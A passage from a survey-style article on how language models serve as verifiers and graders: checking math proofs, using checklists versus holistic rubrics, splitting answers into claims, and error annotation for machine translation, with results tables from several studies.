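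The evidence is mixed on whether models are especially lenient with their own proofs, as we would expect if verifiers tend to repeat flawed steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points out of 7 and slightly underrated those by OpenAI's o3, but o3 underrated its own proofs. After adjusting for each proof's quality and each grader's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that the largest remaining bonus for a model's own family was 0.03 on their scale of 0 to 1.

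### Conventional omissions and equivalent definitions

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in a test by Kong and colleagues, who attribute 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. Typical reasons for rejection were the omission of steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out, equivalent formulations, and harmless choices of notation. In one case, a verifier rejected a stability argument because the argument used a standard linear approximation without rederiving it.

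A verifier can also reject a valid proof because it uses a different but equivalent definition. The Borel sets of the real line are the sets that can be built from open intervals by taking complements and countable unions. Starting from closed intervals gives the same sets, but a verifier rejected a valid proof that did this. Kong and colleagues put five of the 17 false alarms by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, in this category and none of GPT-5.5's. An exemption for standard equivalent definitions would resolve such cases.

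Harmless omissions are harder to define. Kong and colleagues count a proof as valid only if it has no errors, not even one that a small correction would fix. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, they list 11 under citation errors, such as crediting an equality to step 4 when steps 2 and 3 had derived it. By this standard, a verifier should reject a proof for a wrong step number but not for unusual notation. Few mathematicians would draw the line in exactly the same place, and the verifier's prompt did not specify where it was.

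The steps that experts let a proof leave implicit also depend on the field. In complex analysis, experts often accept implicit steps in standard integrals, and DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than Gonzalez and colleagues' experts did. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. A general instruction to grade more strictly would make the errors in complex analysis worse.

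Some false alarms occur when the problem asks for a proof of a false statement. One problem asked for a proof that two conditions together are equivalent to a network having a unique minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point). One of the conditions is not necessary, and a solution showed this with a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as correct but gave the solution 0.75, below the pass mark, because the problem had asked for a proof of the equivalence. A grading criterion that accepts correct refutations would prevent this.

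### Six models and three prompts

Naik and colleagues asked in April 2026 whether checking proofs requires the most expensive models. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort, and four smaller open models: two versions of GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) and two of Qwen3.5 (35 and 122 billion). The proofs came from three expert-graded collections of olympiad-level problems. Where experts had graded from 0 to 7, the team counted only a 7 as correct.

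Balanced accuracy, averaged over all collections and prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The smaller models' main weakness was missing errors. On average, they accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than the larger models did, while the average false-alarm rates of the two groups differed by 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent. When Naik and colleagues ran each check three times, all three verdicts agreed up to 25 percentage points less often for the smaller models than for the larger ones.

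The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt gave minimal instructions, one contained a grading rubric, and the strictest required a step-by-step check. The strictest prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3 points. With that prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, so the loss came from rejecting correct ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, so if GPT-5.2 missed no more errors than before, its false-alarm rate must have risen by at least about 55 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may overlook how the wider structure of a proof resolves what looks like a problem in a single step.

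### Twelve prompts for different errors

Naik and colleagues then looked for prompts that would make a small model find the errors it had missed. They took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs, and GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed one with the help of a correct proof and the grading guidelines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revised a set of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B repeatedly, aiming for at least one prompt to expose the right error in every flawed proof. The search produced twelve prompts, including these four:

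| Prompt | Instruction to the verifier |
|---|---|
| Logic Chain Verifier | For each step, identify the claim and its premises, and check that the claim follows |
| Proof Repair | Try to repair the proof. If it needs any specific change, it is incorrect |
| False Lemma Verifier | Try to refute every stated lemma with a simple counterexample |
| Extreme Skeptic | Assume that the proof is incorrect, and reject it if there is any doubt about any step |

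Logic Chain Verifier found the invalid combination of inequalities that GPT-OSS-120B had repeated. Proof Repair caught the incomplete case analysis. It uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by requiring the model to report each repair as a fault. False Lemma Verifier can only find errors in lemmas that the proof states, so it raised few false alarms but missed many errors.

Together, the twelve prompts caught 137 of the 140 errors according to the paper's results section, or 135 according to its list of contributions, which is at least 96% in either case. Extreme Skeptic, the strictest prompt, caught only 108 by itself. Two other prompts, Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier, disagreed on 51% of the proofs, so one strict prompt cannot replace several that look for different problems.

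Claude Code tuned the prompts on these same 140 proofs, so the 96% doesn't estimate performance on new ones. Claude Code was supposed to keep the prompts general, but some seem to reflect particular proofs. False Lemma Verifier, for instance, includes a warning about splitting a tree by removing an edge, with a star-shaped graph as a counterexample. The labels are also uncertain. Naik and colleagues checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's error descriptions by hand, and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether its own findings matched the descriptions. Still, the same prompts also caught 137 errors with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, though only 90 with Qwen3.5-35B.

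A verifier that rejects a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts reports an error would reject too many correct proofs to be usable. One prompt alone gave false alarms on 37.3% of correct proofs, so the combined rule would reject at least that share.

### Twelve calls and a threshold of eight

A second search therefore aimed for balanced accuracy. It produced a system that makes twelve calls to the model. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt to check, for example, whether the conditions of each theorem hold or whether the proof shows exactly what the problem asked. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

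The prompts are also milder than in the error search. The new sceptical prompt tells the model to look for "real flaws, not nitpicks", and another tells it to sort suspected flaws into fatal and minor ones. A prompt on subject areas tells the model to be lenient about computational details in geometry and to check every case in number theory. This is a simple use of trigger conditions, because the model first identifies the field and then applies the standard for it.

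The twelve-call system helped all four open models. On one of the three collections, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which three runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. (The paper reports a largest gain of 9.1 points in balanced accuracy, but this gain is 9.7.) On another collection, GPT-OSS-120B with the twelve-call system missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. GPT-5.2 at high effort missed 5% of flawed proofs but rejected more correct ones. That collection includes the 200 proofs from the prompt search, so the comparison favours the twelve-call system.

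Two control experiments suggest that using varied, separate prompts matters. Merging all the prompts into one and running it once did about as well as an ordinary single prompt. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times, even with the most favourable threshold, also did worse than the varied set.

### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to a threshold of eight by rejecting a proof as soon as any run reports an error. They reason that models rarely find subtle errors, but when they report one, they usually have a sound argument for it. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding a particular error, five independent runs have an 83% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

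In the simplest version, the model reads the whole proof several times. In a progressive version, it reads the proof once in full, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs. The first figure follows from the other published scores.

| Method | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs passed |
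|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 66% | 92% |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 82% | 85% |

The progressive version was also more efficient than rereading the whole proof. It needs only one call to find an obvious error, and it runs the finer checks only on proofs that passed the earlier ones.

Kong and colleagues applied the same strict rule to a verifier they had trained on expert annotations, accepting a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 held-out proofs, the share of flawed proofs caught rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs passed fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If false alarms had been independent across runs, the share of valid proofs passed would have fallen to 19% (0.814⁸). The eight runs evidently rejected nearly the same valid proofs each time, so the rule added few false alarms but left most of the existing ones in place.

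Huang and colleagues also used the verifiers to improve proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them until the verifier accepted them. The first attempts earned 13 of 42 points. Revising with twelve full readings per check raised the total to 17, and revising with the progressive version raised it to 22. Both methods used about eight to ten times as many tokens as the first attempts. Revision can also make a proof worse, as the score on one problem fell from 6 to 4 under both methods. With only one set of six problems, the difference between 17 and 22 is weak evidence about which verifier is better.

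### When the annotators were wrong

Part of the drop from 92% to 85% in correct proofs passed may not be real. Huang and colleagues reread proofs that the benchmark labelled correct but the progressive verifier had rejected, and sorted the verifier's objections into three groups. Critical objections identify an error that undermines the proof or a skipped step that is hard to fill. Minor objections point to typos or other problems that are easy to fix, and nonsense objections rest on a misunderstanding.

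| Verifier | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms were real errors that the benchmark's annotators had missed, and eight were nonsense. If the 20 cases for GPT-5-mini are typical, its actual false-alarm rate was about 8%, not 15%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B's apparent false alarms were in fact false.

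An independent review would be useful, because Huang and colleagues were judging their own method and had to decide which skipped steps count as hard to fill. Naik and colleagues also used this benchmark, as one of their three collections, so some of the false alarms they counted against GPT-5.2 may have been correct objections.

Experts may also have missed errors in the 94 cases in which GPT-5.5 was supposedly too strict. Kong and colleagues assumed the expert labels were correct when they classified those cases, and their scheme has no category for a mistaken label. However, their experts read each proof in full alongside several model-written analyses, so they probably overlooked fewer errors than the olympiad graders did. Experts could check how many of GPT-5.5's objections were justified by rereading the 95 rejected proofs with those objections at hand.

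### Checking each step and confirming each flaw

Sun (June 2026) tries to catch every flaw without rejecting a proof over an unfounded objection. An AI agent divides the proof into small steps and marks each one "open". It then writes a more detailed version of each step, listing the earlier parts of the proof, outside theorems and routine facts that the step relies on. A step becomes "verified" only if its detailed version is complete and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source.

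To mark a step as "flawed", the agent must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or a theorem applied where its conditions do not hold. Failure to complete a step is not enough. A separate prompt then has the agent check whether the flaw is real, and the step becomes open again if the problem is only one of wording or convention. The system rejects the proof once it confirms a flaw or after five further rounds without progress, and accepts it only when every step is verified.

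The test set had 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Each method ran three times, and the table gives the average number of correct verdicts.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Codex 5.4, detailed steps with confirmation | 8.0 | 10.0 |

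The full method caught every invalid proof, but it got 18 of 21 verdicts right overall, the same as checking one sentence at a time. With only ten invalid proofs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a plain request to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen discussions of these public problems during training. Whether or not it had, this set cannot show that the full method is necessary.

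The three rejected valid proofs all relied on unwritten conventions. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition on the matrix allows those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive for this kind of matrix. The third proof depended on a property that researchers in the field take for granted for certain groups. The system accepted this proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. A confirmation step can only remove objections that the model can identify as mistaken, so it doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant convention.

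### Giving the verifier a solution and a marking scheme

Ma and colleagues measured how much such background helps. Their experts graded 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from reference solutions. A scheme might award two points for a key lemma and cap the total at five if its proof is flawed. Models then graded the same solutions with different amounts of information. The table shows how far their scores were from the experts' on average, and in brackets whether they were too high or too low overall.

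| Information given | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 (+0.92) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
| Plus a reference solution | 1.33 (+0.48) | 2.74 (+2.45) |
| Plus a marking scheme | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
| Plus both | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, both models gave scores that were too high. The marking scheme reduced this bias more than the reference solution did, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Taking the median score of five o3 runs, each given both documents, lowered the average error slightly further, to 0.93. Ma and colleagues call this system ProofGrader.

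The marking scheme had an advantage in this comparison because the experts had graded with the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problems, its scores differed more from the experts'. Such a scheme also requires a known solution, which a new theorem doesn't have.

ProofGrader's remaining large errors were split about evenly between giving too much credit and giving too little. It gave too much credit to proofs that resembled the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when the central claim was false, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a small gap in justification. It was too harsh when it deducted twice for one flaw, required minor justifications, or penalised an early slip in a proof that was otherwise correct.

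### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids these judgments. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks whether each step follows by fixed rules. A false inequality, a missing case or an unproved lemma makes the check fail. The program doesn't accept a gap on the assumption that the author could fill it or that the missing step is obvious.

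Lean does not check whether the formal theorem is the intended one. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against using it for their benchmark partly because a model can produce a valid formal proof of a statement that is weaker than the original problem or different from it, and an expert has to notice the mismatch. The mismatch can be subtle. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. Comparing the two statements is much quicker than checking the whole proof, and a checklist can ask whether they cover the same objects and range of cases, and whether the formal version adds assumptions or weakens the conclusion.

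## Whether structured checklists beat unstructured prompts

A marking scheme brought o3's grades for proofs closer to the experts', but ten generated criteria led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reject most of the faithful answers in RAGTruth. Studies that set out to compare structured with unstructured grading disagree as well. One reason is that "structure" can mean three different changes to the verifier's task:

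| Change | Applied to the bus summary |
|---|---|
| Adding a rubric | The verifier gets five written criteria instead of the question "is this summary correct?" |
| Separating the criteria | The verifier answers the five criteria in five calls instead of one |
| Splitting the text | The verifier lists the summary's claims and checks each one instead of judging the summary as a whole |

A result about one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. For example, checking five criteria in separate calls could work worse than checking them all in one call, even if using the five criteria works much better than using none.

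### Adding a checklist

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* by Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) is the most direct test of adding a checklist. GPT-4o wrote yes/no checklists for every task in six ways. The basic prompt asked for questions about the task's essential requirements. Three variants asked for half as many items, one and a half times as many, or items that anticipate the right answer. In the fifth method, GPT-4o criticised and revised its own list, and the sixth used the prompt from TICK. Eight verifiers (GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) judged the same answers with and without these lists. Without a list, a verifier explained its reasons before giving a verdict, while with one it first answered each item yes, no or not applicable.

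In one task, the verifier had to pick the better answer in each of 885 pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, using one of six kinds of checklist or none. Six of the eight models were least accurate without a checklist. The other two, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, were each least accurate with one of the checklists.

The prompt without a checklist came last for six of the eight models, but this is weaker evidence for checklists than it sounds, because the six kinds of checklist resemble each other. In the extreme case where all six work identically and checklists make no difference, the prompt without one would come last for about half the models by chance, and for at least six of the eight about 14% of the time.

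The evidence for checklists was stronger when they were used selectively. Furuhashi and colleagues had each verifier judge a pair ten times without a checklist and applied one only if enough votes went against the majority. With a threshold of three, for example, a seven-to-three split triggered the checklist but an eight-to-two split did not. Selective use produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist type, whereas chance would produce two or three at the usual 5% level. The method requires more computation because the verifier has to judge every pair several times to determine whether a checklist is needed.

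The gains may not come from structure alone. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, and some items contain the answer, such as one for checking whether the response gives the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 metres. A small verifier using that item gets the fact from a stronger model. Separating the two effects would require giving the free-form verifier GPT-4o's answer as well.

In the other task, the verifiers scored 250 answers from the InFoBench benchmark from 1 to 5. Selective use brought no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations. For every model, both the best and the worst of the seven options were checklists of some kind, so a poor checklist was worse than none. But a gain was also harder to detect in this task, because the experts' scores on InFoBench correlated at only 0.35 for easy tasks and 0.52 for hard ones, while the annotators of LLMBar agreed on over 90% of pairs.

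Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time to see which ones moved Qwen2.5-7B away from the human scores. In the checklists that had reduced agreement on InFoBench, about 41% of the items did so, though most had a small effect. The researchers read a sample of these items and judged more than 85% of them usable. An item can therefore be reasonable and still lower agreement, either because the verifier misapplies it or because the human raters gave it little weight.

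*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern when it tested five models as verifiers on tasks involving images, audio and video. The tasks required a model either to write about such material (understanding) or to produce it (generation). The verifiers worked with no rubric, with six general criteria, or with a checklist for each task, made up of items that Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted and people selected. The table shows the change from no rubric to a checklist. Correlations are with human scores, and percentages are the share of comparisons on which the verifier agreed with people, with "tie" as a possible answer.

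| Verifier | Understanding: scores | Understanding: comparisons | Generation: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.461 → 0.623 | 61.2% → 60.8% | 52.6% → 30.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.456 → 0.745 | 60.5% → 70.6% | 54.7% → 53.8% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.415 → 0.646 | 58.1% → 64.5% | 52.1% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.423 → 0.554 | 58.1% → 53.9% | 52.2% → 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.429 → 0.551 | 57.5% → 56.2% | 47.0% → 48.5% |

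On understanding tasks, checklists improved scoring for all five models but improved comparisons for only two. The pattern on LLMBar, where checklists helped with comparisons but not with scoring, therefore does not hold for all tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained the most, perhaps partly because it had drafted the checklists.

The six general criteria had already lowered GPT-4o's agreement on generation tasks to 32.3%, so its sharp drop there is not specific to checklists. Ties don't explain the drop either, since accuracy with ties excluded still fell from 69.8% to 51.9%, close to chance. GPT-4o evidently had far more trouble than the other models applying written criteria to generated media.

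None of these figures separates misses from false alarms. A rubric can also change what counts as an error, as it did for Asgari and colleagues' cloud reports.

### One full rubric or separate criteria

A report from the research organisation RAND has a title that sounds like a verdict against checklists. In fact Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, did not test any verifier without a rubric. They compared five ways of using one:

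| Method | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | Reads the complete rubric and gives a grade in one call |
| List of items | Judges each item as met or not met in a separate call; a program adds up the results |
| Criteria decomposition | Grades subcriteria that another model, o4-mini, derived from the rubric; a program combines them with fitted weights |
| Metaprompting | Uses a rubric that a model has rewritten in more detail |
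| DSPy | Uses a prompt that software has tuned automatically |

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded four sets of expert-graded material: school essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), long answers about biology (BioTAQ), and logs of agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The measure was the average distance between the model's grade and the expert grade, as a share of the grading scale.

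The headline 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error comes from comparing GPT-4.1 with other models given the same single-rubric prompt, so it shows that stronger models grade better with the same rubric. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8%, against 34.6% for Prometheus 1, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for grading. On TwistDNA, GPT-4.1's error was 3.8%, against 12.9% for GPT-4.1 nano. Dev and colleagues attribute Prometheus's weak results mainly to the older model it was built on.

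Only a comparison of methods within the same model shows the effect of breaking up the rubric. Each cell below gives the error in percent, first with the single rubric and then with the broken-up version.

| Verifier | PERSUADE: single / decomposed | HarmBench: single / decomposed | BioTAQ: single / list of items | TwistDNA: single / list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
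| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

The single rubric had the lower error in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three exceptions were all smaller models on BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 grading items. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained almost 11 points, which is large, but BioTAQ has only 48 answers, and the other two gains are well within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once.

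Criteria decomposition is a poor test of whether separating criteria helps, because it also changed the rubric's wording and the grading formula. O4-mini wrote the subcriteria, and an algorithm fitted their weights to 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fit those examples too closely. The formula could be another reason for the poor results on HarmBench, where the grade, from 0 to 3, was the number of people out of three who judged a response harmful. If they usually agreed, most grades were 0 or 3, and a weighted average of nine subscores would often fall in between.

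The RAND results need not contradict those of Peng and colleagues and of Pan, Lin and colleagues, who found that one call per criterion was more accurate, because the gold labels were different. Those two groups used human answers to single criteria. On PERSUADE, the experts had given each essay one overall grade, so a verifier could judge every subcriterion correctly and still reach a different grade by combining its judgments differently.

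*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) has data on both kinds of label. Experts had given 250 InFoBench answers an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about each instruction's requirements. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did the same. The table shows agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the verifier and the experts rank the answers identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

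| Verifier's task | Compared with | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Experts' overall scores | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes/no questions in separate calls | Experts' yes/no answers | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes/no questions in one call | Experts' yes/no answers | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The last two rows are a fair comparison because both use the same human answers. With all the questions in one call, the models answered yes far too often. The first row has different gold labels, so its higher figures don't prove that an overall score is the better way to grade.

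The experts' overall scores agreed only moderately with their yes/no answers (tau = 0.53). A verifier that reproduced every expert yes/no answer would therefore still rank many responses differently from the experts' overall scores. This may be another reason Furuhashi and colleagues found no gain from checklists on the same benchmark.

The advantage of separate calls was less clear for essays. Huynh and colleagues tested 13 criteria, such as organisation and word choice, across three essay topics. Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of the criteria and never significantly worse. GPT-4o did better on six and worse on four.

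### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose a summary of the transport office's note says only that ridership rose 15% to 46,000 in 2025. A verifier that lists the summary's claims and looks each one up in the note will confirm them all. Nothing on its list prompts it to consider the fare cut, the new line or the office's warning that it cannot separate their effects. If the verifier instead lists the note's claims and looks for each one in the summary, it will find that all three are missing.

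Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. The verifier saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partially supported. Four prompts, each for a single call, told the verifier how to proceed:

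- split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference
- split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each
- do both
- judge the candidate as a whole on correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style, without splitting anything (the holistic rubric)

The last prompt also contains a rubric, so the experiment does not compare a rubric with none. The sharpest differences came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with several right answers. For each of 200 questions, one candidate was an exact copy of the reference, and the other contained only the first half of the answers. These are the accuracies in percent:

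| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Holistic rubric | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Split both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| Split the reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |

Splitting the candidate was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic rubric, including for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested with only those two prompts. Splitting the reference was 12 to 21 points more accurate than the holistic rubric and used 28% to 29% more tokens. A verifier that called every candidate supported would score 50% on this test. GPT-4.1 did little better when it split the candidate, because it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

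Doing both cost more and was less accurate than splitting only the reference. An extra list of confirmed claims may make an incomplete answer look better supported, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The wording of the prompts might explain part of the gap, since the holistic rubric mentions completeness and the first prompt for splitting the candidate answer does not. Zhang wrote a version of the splitting prompt that explicitly asks for completeness. With this version, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% on a sample of 50 cases, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic rubric. Telling a verifier to look for omissions evidently doesn't help much if the procedure gives it only a list of what the answer contains.

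Splitting the candidate is better suited to finding false claims, such as the invented 72% in the original bus summary. In the TruthfulQA dataset, where the wrong candidates are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting was about three points more accurate than the holistic rubric for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, and not significantly different for the other two models.

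#### When omissions should not count

The ASQA labels favour verifiers that check the reference claim by claim, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference's content, and these verifiers check for missing content. A person might judge some of these answers complete enough. For example, one answer about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution gave its ratification date, December 6, 1865, but left out its passage by Congress, which the reference also covered.

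To test this, Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that the original labels called incomplete. This reversed the order of the methods:

| Correct verdicts out of 60, by the hand-made labels | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Holistic rubric | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Split the reference | 50 | 51 | 52 |

Neighbouring methods differ by only one or two cases, and a single person made the labels, possibly after seeing the verifiers' outputs, so the results don't establish that splitting the candidate is better by human standards. But the reversal is easy to explain, because the method that finds the most omissions loses the most when omissions no longer count.

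The same thing happened with 100 answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote themselves. Splitting the reference led the verifiers to accept only 16% to 38% of the full answers. Some of the rejected answers probably left out something in the reference, but a user may not have missed it.

A developer therefore has to decide which omissions matter before choosing what to split. A good summary can leave out many of the details in the transport office's note. With a criterion such as "the summary states that the office cannot separate the two effects", the verifier can look for one omission without having to flag all the others. To write that criterion, the developer has to go through the source, as when splitting the reference, but also judge which details are important.

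### Error lists for translations

Translation is a useful field for comparing error lists with plain scores, because professionals use both. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each faulty passage and assigns it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. The score is calculated from these errors. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Error Span Annotation (ESA) omits the categories, and the annotator gives a score from 0 to 100 after marking the errors.

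Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" An annotator might mark "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one, for a total of −11. A score of 25% alone would show that the translation is bad, but not what to fix.

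Language models first graded translations by giving only a score. In 2023, GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM instead prompted them to list errors in the MQM style, using short instructions and a few examples. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses a prompt of this type that names six error categories and three severities but defines none of them, so the prompt is less detailed than a checklist with definitions and trigger conditions.

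Early results favoured looking for errors in a translation before scoring it. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that EAPrompt, which combines reasoning with error analysis, was more consistent and agreed better with people than GEMBA's bare scores. *LLMs Are Not Scorers* (2025) notes that models asked only for a score often repeat the same whole numbers, which makes similar translations hard to tell apart.

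#### WMT 2025

The WMT results for 2025 are less clear. The organisers asked GPT-4.1 for scores with a template prompt modelled on ESA. *GEMBA V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025), a separate entry, uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to list errors in the MQM style. A program then weights each error 25, 5 or 1 by severity and combines ten runs. The table shows how well each method ranked whole translation systems and different translations of the same passage, averaged over 14 language pairs. A perfect score is 1.

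| Method | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ESA-style prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA V2, error list | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |

The error list did better on single passages and worse on whole systems. On two further language pairs, it did better on both. But the two methods also used different models and numbers of runs, so the prompt may not be the cause. Neither method did as well on single passages as chrF, a formula that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. chrF has the advantage of using the reference, which the two language models were not given.

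The 2025 task also had a separate test of marking errors. Lavie and colleagues report that automatic methods still fell well short of people, especially in marking the exact passage and judging the error's severity.

#### The same model with different instructions

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) varied only the instructions given to GPT-5.2, which looked for errors in 600 English–Russian translations that professional linguists had annotated. Some prompts followed the human guidelines for MQM or ESA. Others followed RATE, a scheme with five levels of severity and fewer categories, which the linguists had also used. The F1 score measures how well the model's marked errors match the linguists', and ranking accuracy is the share of translation pairs where the model identified the better one. All figures are in percent.

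| Instructions | F1 for errors | Ranking accuracy | F1 after adding two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 27.0 | 60.7 | 34.7 |
| MQM guidelines | 31.4 | 63.0 | – |
| ESA guidelines | 35.5 | 59.3 | – |
| RATE, brief | 34.2 | 59.7 | 45.7 |
| RATE, full definitions | 31.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| RATE, full definitions with short examples | 39.3 | 56.7 | 44.8 |
| A human expert | 45.5 | 75.3 | – |

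(GEMBA-MQM already comes with examples of its own, which the two worked examples replaced in the last column.)

Full definitions without examples did worse than brief instructions. Adding short examples to show the boundaries between categories raised the F1 score by eight points. Once the prompt also contained two complete translations with their errors marked, the three RATE versions performed almost equally well. Good examples seem to have conveyed most of what the definitions did. Instructions still mattered, since GEMBA-MQM scored about ten points lower with the same examples.

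The RATE prompts had some advantage because the experts had followed the same scheme. But the brief version also beat the MQM guidelines on translations that other annotators had marked under MQM. Its F1 score was 38.9 against 36.2 for English–German and 47.7 against 39.3 for Chinese–English.

Without the worked examples, instructions that produced better error lists did not produce better rankings. The version with the highest F1 score had the lowest ranking accuracy, though with only 300 pairs a difference of a few points could be chance. The two worked examples improved both measures, raising ranking accuracy to between 63.3% and 65.3% for every set of instructions tested with them. All of these prompts ask for errors, so the experiment doesn't compare them with a prompt that asks only for a score.

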